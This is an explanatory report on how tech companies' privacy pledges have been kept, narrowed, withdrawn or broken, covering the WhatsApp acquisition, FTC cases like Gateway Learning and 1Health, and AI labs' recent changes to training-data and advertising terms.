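# Broken technology privacy pledges and the durability of AI lab promises

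## What a privacy pledge is, and what it means for one to hold

A privacy pledge is a company's public statement that it will, or will not, do something with people's data in future, such as sell it, show it to advertisers or keep it after the customer has left. Technology companies have made such pledges since the 1990s, and many later departed from them, often after a sale, a bankruptcy or a new plan for making money. AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, now make similar pledges about what their users type in, as well as pledges about how they will test and restrain the models themselves. More is known about how the older privacy pledges turned out, so they offer some evidence about which promises last. That evidence is limited because few cases are well documented, and a pledge that ended in a lawsuit leaves more records than one a company quietly honoured.

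A company can break one privacy pledge while keeping another. In 2014, when Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, WhatsApp emailed its users that nothing would change for them, according to PhoneArena's *FTC approves Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp*. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share their phone numbers with Facebook to help target advertising, as DW reported in *WhatsApp to share user numbers with Facebook* (2016). The same announcement kept the promise that messages were encrypted and that neither WhatsApp nor Facebook could read them. The software's design, as well as company policy, supported this promise, whereas the one about user data depended on policy alone.

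### The forms a pledge can take

A pledge is binding if someone outside the company can enforce it and penalize violations. The table lists forms of pledge roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interview remark | Customers and the press, by leaving or complaining; occasionally a regulator | The company, at any time |
| Blog post | The same people, and a consumer regulator if the post misled customers | The company, at any time |
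| Privacy policy | A consumer regulator | The company, at least for data it has yet to collect |
| Contract | The other party, in court | Both parties, though consumer terms often let the company amend them alone |
| Consent order (a settlement with a regulator) | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, sometimes at the company's request |
| Merger commitment (a condition for approval of an acquisition) | The competition authority | The competition authority |
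| Statute | A regulator, or anyone to whom the law gives a right to sue | The legislature |
| Corporate charter | Directors and shareholders; for a nonprofit, usually a state attorney general | Directors and shareholders, by vote |
| Software design | Nobody needs to, while the company lacks the means to break the pledge | The company, by releasing new software |

Remarks and blog posts take almost no money or effort to make. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2014 that "We are absolutely not going to change plans around WhatsApp", which describes only current plans. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum used similar wording in *Setting the record straight*, a WhatsApp blog post of March 2014. After listing the personal details that WhatsApp did not collect, he added that "we really have no plans to change that". A company can write such a sentence truthfully and make new plans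 a year later. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI labs' conduct, urges labs to distinguish explanations of their plans from binding commitments. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, goes further, arguing that a statement of ethical commitment carries no information about intent unless the companies that make such statements also act on them in practice.

In the United States, even a statement that is easy to make can become legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection and competition regulator, has enforced companies' privacy policies since the late 1990s under its power over unfair and deceptive trade practices (Solove and Hartzog, 2014). According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, this power covers written promises on a website or in any other company literature, but it does not require a company to post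 a policy, so a company that promises little gives the FTC little to enforce. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, reports polling by Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania in which between 55% and 65% of US consumers believed that a site with a privacy policy will not share their information with other companies, although such a policy may say that the company shares everything.

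A consent order places duties on a company that the regulator can enforce with fines. It typically results from a settlement after the regulator charges the company with deceiving its customers. The maximum civil penalty for violating a final FTC order is $53,088, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), the official schedule, which was still current in July 2026. Each violation is a separate offence, and if a company continues to disobey the order, each day counts as one, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. A single failure that lasted a year would therefore expose a company to about $19.4 million in penalties.

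Merger commitments can include monitoring. When Google bought the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, the terms in the European Commission's *Mergers* (2020) were set for ten years. They gave a monitoring trustee, an outside body that checks compliance, access to Google's records and staff. Unlike these commitments, a statute binds a company whether or not it has promised anything.

The ranking is less certain towards the bottom of the table. A charter mostly sets out who runs a company and what they must consider, and the people who hold the votes can amend it, so in at least that respect it is weaker than a statute. Software design is not binding in the sense above, but it can be the hardest pledge to break, because a company cannot hand over data it cannot read. However, the company also writes the next version of the software, and customers who cannot inspect that version must again trust the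 company.

### Five outcomes

Imagine a photo-storage service that promises never to use its customers' photos for advertising. Its pledge can meet one of five fates.

- Kept: the company honours the pledge under pressure. In a year of heavy losses an advertiser offers money for the photos, and the service refuses.
- Narrowed: the company honours the pledge in a smaller scope. The service still withholds the photos but starts to pass on the places where customers took them.
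- Withdrawn: the company openly cancels the pledge for the future. The service announces that it will use photos uploaded from next March onwards, and leaves the older ones alone.
- Broken: the company violates the pledge while it is still in force. The service sells access to the photos while the promise is still on its website.
- Untested: the pledge has never come under pressure. The service is tiny and no advertiser has ever asked.

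Customers who hear that a company has withdrawn a pledge can stop uploading, move to a rival or decide that they do not mind. They lose that choice when the company violates the pledge, because they keep relying on a promise it has already stopped keeping. If the pledge contained the word "never", many customers will call a withdrawal a broken promise too, which is reasonable in everyday speech. But the law treats withdrawals and violations differently, and the difference depends largely on which data the company uses.

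In April 2014, while Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp was pending, the FTC warned both companies in a letter that WhatsApp's promises would survive the change of owner. The companies had to get users' affirmative consent before making any material change to how they used data already collected. For data not yet collected, the FTC only recommended letting users opt out. A retroactive change, which applies new terms to data collected under the old ones, is therefore much closer to a violation than to a withdrawal, even if the company announces it in advance. In a later warning quoted by Sourcepoint, a privacy-software vendor, the FTC stated that a business "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments after collecting users' data".

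A company that withdraws a pledge openly can still hurt people. *Branding Privacy* (Ohm, 2013), a law review article on sudden changes to privacy terms, observes that such changes reach users long after they have stopped paying attention. Some users also feel locked in because they have already put time into a service or because it has no serious competitor, which makes their right to leave less useful than it seems.

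### What puts a pledge under pressure

Six kinds of event, rather than time alone, test a pledge: an acquisition, a new business model, new leadership, insolvency, a government demand and competition.

*Privacy and the Commitment Problem*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that new managers may not share the founders' regard for privacy after an acquisition. If that regard is holding down revenue, the company is worth more to a buyer who lacks it, so a sale is especially likely when the pledge costs the company most. Young companies also commonly change their business models. Ohm cites the software pioneer Mitch Kapor's estimate that roughly 15 to 20 percent of the companies Kapor's fund backs have gone through radical transformations. Ohm argues that companies which change direction after building large databases too often put the data to new uses,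 breaking the promises they made at sign-up.

New leaders inherit promises they did not make and may never have liked. When a company becomes insolvent, its customer database may be one of the few assets left to sell to repay creditors. Government demands are different because a court can order a company to hand over or preserve data even when its managers would prefer to delete it. Competition weakens promises more slowly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that rivals can undercut AI labs that spend money on safety, so the labs' commitments tend to erode over time.

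These events often happen together. The sale of a company can bring new leaders and a new business model in the same month, and then nobody can say with confidence which of them led the company to break its pledge.

### Why companies make promises they later regret

Economists and game theorists treat this as a problem of credible commitment. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as a course of action an actor binds itself to, so that backing out would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. People believe a promise when breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer on an idea that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott introduced in 1977, explains that a policy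 is unreliable when a later decision-maker will have both the means and the motive to abandon it. Encryption can limit the means to break a privacy pledge, and a fine can reduce the motive. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, adds that a commitment works only if outsiders can observe it and it is irreversible.

A young company has good reason to make a privacy pledge. It needs customers, and because its data is worth little, the pledge costs it almost nothing that year. An example extended from the discussion under the Princeton CITP post shows how these incentives change. Suppose the photo service has a million customers. It can charge each of them $20 a year and earn another $2 by selling their data, or charge $22 and promise not to sell it. Either way it takes in $22 million. If it charges $22 but secretly sells the data, and a tenth of its customers find out and leave, it takes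 in 900,000 × $24, or $21.6 million. That is $400,000 less than it would earn by keeping its promise, so it has a financial reason to keep it.

Now suppose the data becomes more valuable and buyers pay $12 per customer. Cheating brings in 900,000 × $34, or $30.6 million, against $22 million for honesty. The company gains $8.6 million by breaking a promise it may have made sincerely. Suppose also that an FTC order covers the promise, and that a violation would cost the full daily penalty for a year, about $19.4 million. Cheating is then profitable only if the chance of detection is below about 44%, so even a large fine may deter nobody if there are no inspections.

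Another limit of the fine is that it applies only to violations, and the company can lawfully announce that it will sell data collected from now on. If the same tenth of customers leave, the company eventually earns the same extra $8.6 million and pays no penalty, unless the order also forbids the new use. This kind of legal enforcement protects customers from deception much better than it protects them from an announced change of policy.

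Customers who foresee this will not pay the extra $2. Princeton CITP calls this a market failure, because the company would like to sell privacy, some customers would like to buy it, and no one can make the offer believable. A contract could do so in principle, but the average customer cannot tell whether a long contract is enforceable or full of loopholes. The post acknowledges a rival explanation, that people hand over their data for next to nothing because they do not value privacy very much, even if they tell pollsters otherwise. Customers would behave the same way under either explanation, and the post leaves open how many would pay enough to replace the lost revenue.

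### Three kinds of promise from AI labs

AI labs make promises about user data, about safety measures and about corporate structure.

A lab's promise about user data, such as a promise not to train its models on customers' conversations, is an ordinary privacy pledge, and the ordinary law applies. Sourcepoint notes that the FTC published two reminders in less than two months that companies must uphold their privacy commitments in the context of AI.

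Promises about safety measures include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or halting its training if the required safeguards are not ready. The best-known early set is the eight voluntary commitments the White House secured from 15 companies in 2023, seven in July and eight in September. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies promised to ensure their products were safe before public release, secure their systems and earn public trust. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a lab could release a weaker model without being bound by it.

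Safety promises usually lack a counterparty like the customer in a privacy pledge. A customer whose photos end up with an advertiser has a specific grievance and can switch to another service. Most of the people a safety measure protects are not customers, and they cannot opt out of the risk by closing an account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded in April 2026 that labs revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally and that no institution can compel a leading lab to modify, delay or withdraw a release. AI Lab Watch suggests a partial answer to competitive pressure. If a measure would be costly and ineffective for a single lab, that lab can commit to it on condition that all the other leading labs do the same, and explain what assurance it would accept.

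Promises about corporate structure concern who controls the lab and for what purpose. A lab may pledge that a nonprofit will stay in charge, or register as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Such a promise helps determine who will make the decisions when keeping the lab's other promises becomes expensive, though it does not by itself protect data or ensure that models are tested.

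## Rewriting the terms when the business model changes

A company that finds a new way to make money from its customers' data can usually change its privacy policy rather than violate it. United States law largely allows such changes for data the company has not yet collected, but is much stricter about data it already holds. Several AI companies have recently changed how they use their users' conversations, and most of the arguments about those changes concern how the companies notified users, which setting they made the default, and what happened to older chats.

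### How a company changes a promise

Companies commonly reserve the right to amend their privacy policies, in a clause that customers accept when they sign up. Some attach conditions to that right. Gateway Learning, the American company that sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised on its website that if it changed its policy, customers could opt out of having their information shared. This is a promise about procedure, which a company can break separately from its original promise about privacy.

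When a company's plans change, it writes new terms. It can post them for customers to find, announce them by email, or show a pop-up that customers must answer before continuing. Few people see terms that are only posted. King, Klyman and colleagues note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that consumers rarely read privacy policies and that reading them all would take hundreds of hours.

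The company then picks a default. Under an opt-in default it uses a person's data only if that person agrees, and under an opt-out default it uses the data unless the person objects. The choice matters because few people change settings. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of having their data used for training. If 7% of a million customers changed the setting under either default, the company would get the data of 930,000 people with an opt-out default and 70,000 with an opt-in default. Some people who leave the setting alone have no objection, so the difference does not measure how many customers would refuse if asked directly. But many people in the survey misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would do.

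Next, the company sets a deadline, after which customers must accept the new terms or stop using the service. Finally, it decides what to do with the data it already has. It can leave that data under the old terms, ask each customer for permission to use it in the new way, or apply the new terms to everything. US regulators have concentrated on the third option, which is a retroactive change.

### The American rule on old data

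The FTC first challenged a material change to a company's privacy policy, meaning one important enough to affect customers' decisions, in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning. Since 2000 Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. The FTC alleged that in April 2003 Gateway began renting parents' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed it to provide information to "reputable companies". According to the FTC's complaint (2004), Gateway did nothing else to tell customers about the change and kept renting out information it had collected before it. It suspended the rentals on about 1 July.

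Gateway's rentals before 20 June plainly broke its pledge, and the FTC charged that its promises were false. The promise was no longer on the website after that date, so the agency also relied on its power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the injury was unwanted post and telemarketing calls. Parents could hardly have avoided it, since they had handed over the information before the new terms existed. Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, summed up the agency's position: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." A third charge was that Gateway had broken the promise in its amendment clause to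 tell customers about changes.

Gateway settled without admitting a violation. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2004) barred it from disclosing anything collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer opted in. It also had to get opt-in consent before applying any later material change to data it already held. The order was due to end on 10 September 2024. Gateway paid $4,608, its profit from the rentals. A company that gives back only its profit ends up roughly where it would have been had it kept its promise, apart from legal costs and any customers it loses. The FTC can seek large daily penalties only if the company later violates the order.

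The agency went somewhat further in June 2023, in a case against 1Health.io, a genetic-testing company formerly called Vitagene. From 2017 to 2020, the company said it would share customers' health information only in limited circumstances, such as with a customer's doctor or the testing laboratory. In 2020 it rewrote its policy to allow sharing with supermarket chains and makers of nutrition products and supplements, among others. The FTC charged that the company applied this change to existing customers without notifying them or getting their consent. In announcing the case, the agency objected to the new permission itself and did not describe any transfer of data to such companies.

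1Health agreed to pay $75,000 and to get consent before sharing health data with third parties, whether customers had supplied it before or after the 2020 change. Any buyer of the business would have to accept the order's terms by contract, which protects customers from the kind of change that often follows a sale. The FTC made the order final in September 2023. The case also covered ordinary broken promises. For example, the company had left nearly 2,400 health reports in publicly accessible online storage.

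FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI in February 2024. They wrote that AI companies had "powerful business incentives" to turn user data into training material and might be tempted to change their privacy policies to permit it. They warned that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using data for AI training and to inform customers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". This warning addresses only changes that are both retroactive and hidden. Samuel Levine, who led the consumer bureau at the time of the 1Health case, had put the rule more broadly, saying that the law prohibits companies from "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data".

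The two versions differ on whether a company may use old data in a new way if it prominently announces the change and lets people opt out. Levine's version forbids this, while the staff warning does not clearly address it. Gateway and 1Health leave the question open because both companies allegedly changed their terms without proper notice, and both cases ended in settlements. The opt-in requirement in their orders shows what the FTC considers an adequate remedy, but a consent order binds only the company that signs it.

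| How the company makes the change | Data it collects afterwards | Data it already holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It posts new terms and tells nobody | Risky, and deceptive if it had promised to give notice | Unfair, in the FTC's view |
| It announces the change and lets customers opt out | Generally allowed | Forbidden on Levine's reading, and short of the consent the FTC's orders require |
| It asks each customer to opt in | Allowed | Allowed |

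As the middle column shows, the rule lets a company promise never to do something, attract customers with that promise, and then cancel it for everything those customers type from next month onwards. The FTC made the same distinction between existing and future data in its 2014 letter to Facebook and WhatsApp.

### Whether the FTC still enforces the rule

On 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) identifies it as the first privacy case under the FTC's general consumer-protection power since Andrew Ferguson became chair in 2025. OkCupid had told users that it would share their personal information only with certain kinds of recipient, or after giving them a chance to opt out. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave an unrelated company nearly three million user photos, along with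 location and other data, without contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in the recipient, which Tonsager's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* identifies as the AI company Clarifai.

"The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make," said Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer bureau. The case supports him on deception, but OkCupid allegedly violated its policy while the policy was in force, and did not rewrite it first. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* points out that the complaint contains a single count of deception and no claim of unfairness, the theory the FTC used against retroactive changes in the Gateway case. The settlement bars the companies from misrepresenting their data practices and requires them to keep records and report to the agency,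 but they pay nothing. The alleged transfer took place in September 2014, so users waited more than eleven years for a remedy.

Other signs suggest that the FTC is less interested in AI companies in particular. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 consent order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, and in January 2026 Mufarrige said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's plans for new rules, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). The agency has also removed from its website at least three AI-related posts from the previous chair's tenure, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which cites a report in Wired. In July 2026 the FTC did propose a policy statement on deception by AI companies, but it concerns companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes.

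The rule still stands, since the statute behind it has not changed and a later Commission could bring cases over conduct from these years. Today a lab runs a real risk of an FTC case if it lies about its current practices, and probably a smaller risk if it openly applies new terms to old chats, although state regulators and private plaintiffs may also sue over that.

Such enforcement also affects what companies are willing to promise. ArentFox Schiff advises clients to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are sure the statement is true and will stay true until they next update the policy. A company that follows this advice will deceive fewer people but also give them fewer promises to rely on.

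### What studies of policies over time have measured

Individual cases cannot show how often companies weaken their promises. Several research groups have studied large collections of old privacy policies, mostly recovered from the Internet Archive's saved copies of web pages.

The largest study, *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), covers more than a million English-language policies from over 130,000 websites. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Its reading level rose from just below US grade 12 in 2000 to above grade 13, or college level, in 2019. Phrases such as "may include" and "may collect" also became more common, and the researchers suggest that policies may be becoming more ambiguous.

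Amos and colleagues also counted a policy as updated when its text differed by at least 5% from the version six months before. These updates peaked in 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Policies that used the new law's vocabulary had grown by an average of 136 lines, compared with 15 for the others. Much of the rewriting is therefore a response to law, and the new text often gives customers more information than the old.

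Tao and colleagues did similar work on AI companies, collecting 74 versions of privacy policies and identifying 3,463 sentence-level edits. They found 22 versions from OpenAI between February 2021 and June 2025 and 13 from Anthropic between February 2023 and May 2025, about one every ten weeks at each company. Most of the edits added text. The researchers compared the dates with 18 events in the industry and concluded that product releases and regulatory action mainly drove the changes, though matching dates are only modest evidence of a cause.

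Some of the edits favoured users. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged GDPR violations, OpenAI explained its use of training data more fully and gave users more control over it. Other edits weakened commitments slightly. The French lab Mistral once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter out personal information and later changed this to "good practices". Few customers would notice such an edit, and it would be hard to build a legal case on it.

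A policy can also become less accurate while its wording stays the same. Hashmi, Waheed and colleagues examined 5,240 versions of 268 Android apps released between 2008 and 2016 in *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021). They inspected each app's code and network traffic to see what personal data it collected or passed on, and checked whether its policy disclosed this. The share of apps that complied with their own policies fell from 33.16% in 2011 to 10.76% in 2016.

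The direction of that result is more convincing than its size. The researchers could not recover policies from before 2012, so they matched the earliest apps with later policies. Since policies tend to grow longer and disclose more over time, this may have made the early apps look more compliant than they were. But comparing neighbouring versions of the same apps also shows violations increasing. Among versions released in 2016, 9.2% had more violations by the app's own code than the version before, and 2.5% had fewer.

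These studies measured length, vocabulary, the frequency of changes and compliance, but not the share of rewritten policies that withdrew or narrowed a promise. There is therefore no base rate for comparison with the well-known cases.

### Anthropic's consumer terms in August 2025

For years Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attracted customers partly by not training on their conversations. On 28 August 2025 it changed this policy for Free, Pro and Max users, including those using its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice over whether their data would help improve Claude.

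*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had used chats for training only if a user switched the setting on, but now it would use them unless the user switched it off. It also began keeping data for five years instead of 30 days if users allowed training, while the period stayed at 30 days for those who declined. The 30-day period already had exceptions before the change, such as conversations that violated Anthropic's usage rules, which the company could keep for up to two years.

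The new terms covered only new or resumed chats and coding sessions, so most old data stayed under the old terms, as the FTC's rule requires. Resumed chats are a less clear case, because adding one line to a conversation from the spring brought it under the new terms, and Anthropic's announcement made no exception for the earlier messages. Wheeler also notes that Anthropic may still process content that users report or that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out.

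Existing users saw a pop-up and had to make a choice by a deadline to keep using Claude. heise online's *Opt-out required* and The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* both gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, the date now in its announcement. Wheeler gives 25 September as the effective date of the revised privacy policy.

Anthropic said that training on chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, with fewer false alarms, and would improve later models' coding, analysis and reasoning. According to heise online, it justified the longer retention by saying that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over a long period makes a model's behaviour more stable. This is a good argument for keeping training data longer than 30 days, but a weaker one for keeping it for five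 years, which is long enough for two and a half to three such development cycles.

Loizos (2025), in the TechCrunch article *Anthropic users face a new choice*, suspected a more commercial motive, arguing that Anthropic needed large amounts of high-quality conversation data to compete with OpenAI and Google. The two explanations can both be true, since improving a model also makes it more competitive.

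Loizos also criticised the pop-up, which had a prominent black "Accept" button and, below it, a much smaller switch for training that Anthropic had already set to "On". A user in a hurry could accept the terms without noticing the switch. EMARKETER, a market research company, also objected that the default placed the burden on users. Anthropic's defence is that every existing user had to get past this screen, could change the setting at any time, and could keep a chat out of future training by deleting it. That is far more notice than Gateway gave its customers. But most users may still leave the default alone despite the notice, and deleting a chat does not change a model already trained on it.

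On the available evidence, Anthropic withdrew its pledge on training rather than breaking it. It announced the change, gave people about a month and then extended the deadline. The old 30-day rule still applied to users who declined to take part.

The company also kept its pledge to commercial customers in full. The new terms did not apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or developers using Claude's API. Loizos notes that OpenAI similarly protects its business customers' data from use in training. Large customers negotiate contracts, employ lawyers and can take a lot of money elsewhere, which probably explains much of the difference, though neither company has said so.

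Consumers who disliked the change had few alternatives. King and colleagues examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some offered no opt-out, and four appeared to include children's chats. The researchers date the policies to May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Wheeler's account of Anthropic's earlier terms, but the finding about Anthropic fits the terms it introduced in August. When every large competitor has the same default, the threat of losing customers does little to protect a privacy pledge.

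### Ads in ChatGPT

Before OpenAI turned to advertising, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" for the company's business model and said he found the combination of ads and AI uniquely unsettling. He was speaking at Harvard University in 2024, though reports disagree on whether it was in May or October. Altman ranked ads below the company's other options but did not rule them out. Customers who took the remark as a promise could not enforce it, and only OpenAI could judge whether the other options had run out.

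OpenAI made more definite statements in January 2026, when it published principles for advertising. It said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalisation, and there would always be a way to avoid ads. The company also wrote that it did not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. These are written pledges to consumers about current and future conduct, and the FTC could treat a violation as deception.

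OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, with adults on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ads help pay for the infrastructure behind these plans. The more expensive plans have no ads. Free users can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer messages a day.

Advertisers do not see chats, memories or personal details, and receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But the privacy promise does not stop OpenAI itself from using private conversations for advertising. It chooses ads by matching them with the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. The matching could still leak some information to advertisers. If a shop's ad appeared only beside conversations about divorce, the shop would learn something about everyone who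 clicked on it. OpenAI says it will include safeguards against narrow targeting, which would reduce this risk, and that ads cannot appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

OpenAI words some of these protections more firmly than others. It says three things "will always remain true": answers stay independent, conversations stay private and people keep meaningful control. But it describes how it chooses ads, and its decision not to show them to users it believes are under 18, as arrangements "during" the test. It also expects to add new ad formats and new ways for businesses to buy ads. OpenAI could change much about advertising in ChatGPT without going back on anything it has called permanent.

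The principles have changed little. When OpenAI expanded the test in March 2026, it wrote that they "remain the same". On 11 August it announced that ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and left the February text in place beneath the announcement. However, the February text omits two promises from the January version: never to sell data to advertisers and not to optimise for time spent. Its section on long-term value instead describes how ads can help people discover products. Leaving a promise out of a later post does not cancel it, and OpenAI has not announced that it withdrew either one. Still, the promise about time spent matters because advertising revenue tends to grow as people use a service more.

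For now, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports. In March it cited "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of users dismissing ads. These figures measure how people reacted. To test whether ads influence answers, someone, preferably from outside the company, would need to compare the answers that similar users get with and without ads. The principles do not provide for an outside auditor.

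### Meta's use of AI chats, and a researcher's objection

On 16 December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, started using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see. Someone who talked to the assistant about hiking might then see ads for hiking boots. Meta had announced the change on 1 October, but users could not opt out except by not talking to the assistant. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or political views.

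Meta's change did not at first apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Their data-protection laws are stricter than US federal law, so legal risk is a likely reason. Meta's business already depended on personalised ads, and the new terms extended that practice to a new kind of data, whereas OpenAI had to introduce advertising to people who had begun using ChatGPT without it.

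That history was central to the objection raised by Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for about two years. She resigned on the day the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay on 11 February 2026. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no other agenda, and she worried that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood, though she did not think ads were wrong in themselves. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but argued that later ones might not, because the new source of revenue would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules.

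Hitzig compared this with early Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. From 2009, a vote was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012, Facebook proposed to abolish the system. Fewer than 1% of users voted, most of them against the proposal, and Facebook went ahead. This amendment clause failed because it gave users a formal power to stop the change but set a threshold they had almost no chance of reaching.

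Her essay proposed three alternatives. The first was a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI for valuable work would pay a surcharge to fund free access for others, much as US telephone companies contribute to a fund for rural and low-income customers. The second was to accept advertising but give an independent body binding authority over how the company uses conversation data. The third was to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests. She cited a Swiss health-data cooperative as a partial model for this.

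The cross-subsidy would reduce OpenAI's need for advertising revenue, which would reduce its motive to weaken the principles. One lab would find it difficult to adopt alone, because business customers could move to a competitor that charged no surcharge. The independent body would leave the motive in place but take the final decision away from the people who feel it most. The body's value would depend on whether the company could later dissolve it or change its powers. A trust would go furthest, but OpenAI's computers have to process a conversation to answer it, so the trust would also need a way to check what else the company did with the text.

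## WhatsApp after its sale to Facebook

Like a change of business model, a change of owner can lead a company to rewrite its privacy pledges. The best-documented example is WhatsApp, which Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded in 2009. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, agreed in February 2014 to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion. Authorities in the United States, Europe and India later examined how the two companies shared data under different laws, so the case gives some idea of how much the law mattered.

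### What the founders promised

In November 2009 Koum wrote on the company's blog that WhatsApp would "not ever sell your personal information to anyone". In a June 2012 post he explained why the service carried no advertising. He wrote that many engineers at companies that sell ads spend their days collecting and mining personal data, whereas at WhatsApp "Your data isn't even in the picture". WhatsApp charged some users a small annual fee instead of running ads. Both of Koum's statements appear in *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2016), filed with the FTC by two American privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Digital Democracy.

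WhatsApp's July 2012 privacy policy was more specific. The company promised not to use people's phone numbers to send marketing messages, or share the numbers with third-party companies for those companies' marketing, without consent. It also said it collected no location data and kept no copies of delivered messages.

However, the policy also had a section on mergers, sales and bankruptcy. *Meta Platforms Inc vs Competition Commission Of India & Ors* (Bhushan, 2025), an Indian appeal judgment, quotes this section, in which WhatsApp reserved the right to transfer the information it had collected from users if another company acquired WhatsApp. A customer who read both passages could not have told whether a new owner would need consent to use the data for advertising.

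When the sale was announced on 19 February 2014, Koum told users that they could still count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication", and that the founders would not have agreed to a deal that compromised their principles. Five days later, Zuckerberg said in an interview that the service would "operate completely autonomously", and ruled out changing plans for WhatsApp's user data. In March, a Facebook spokesperson said that WhatsApp would honour its commitments to privacy and security.

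### The FTC's letter and the change of August 2016

Despite the companies' assurances, EPIC and CDD asked the FTC on 6 March 2014 to investigate the purchase. Jessica Rich, head of the agency's consumer bureau, sent both companies the warning letter of 10 April. She treated the privacy policy, the blog post and Zuckerberg's interview remark together as "clear promises to consumers", which made the remark, though weak on its own, part of a possible deception case.

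Rich's second legal basis was an existing consent order from an earlier privacy case, which required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing their information beyond their privacy settings. At the time, each violation could cost the company up to $16,000.

The letter was weaker than it looked. In it, Rich insisted on consent only for data WhatsApp already held, and a footnote stated that the views were Rich's own and not necessarily those of the Commission, which decides whether to bring cases.

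Facebook completed the purchase in October 2014. In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its annual fee, which left it with almost no revenue from its users. On 25 August it announced its first new terms in four years. WhatsApp would share its users' phone numbers and when they last used the app with Facebook, which could use this data to suggest friends and choose ads.

Existing users had 30 days to opt out. The screen on which WhatsApp asked them to accept the terms, which EPIC and CDD reproduced, did not mention the transfer. Users had to open a second screen to find the data-sharing setting, which was on by default. Opting out stopped Facebook from using the information for ads and product suggestions, but Facebook still received it for other purposes, such as fighting spam and measuring how people used the services. Bhushan recounts that people who joined after the change could not opt out.

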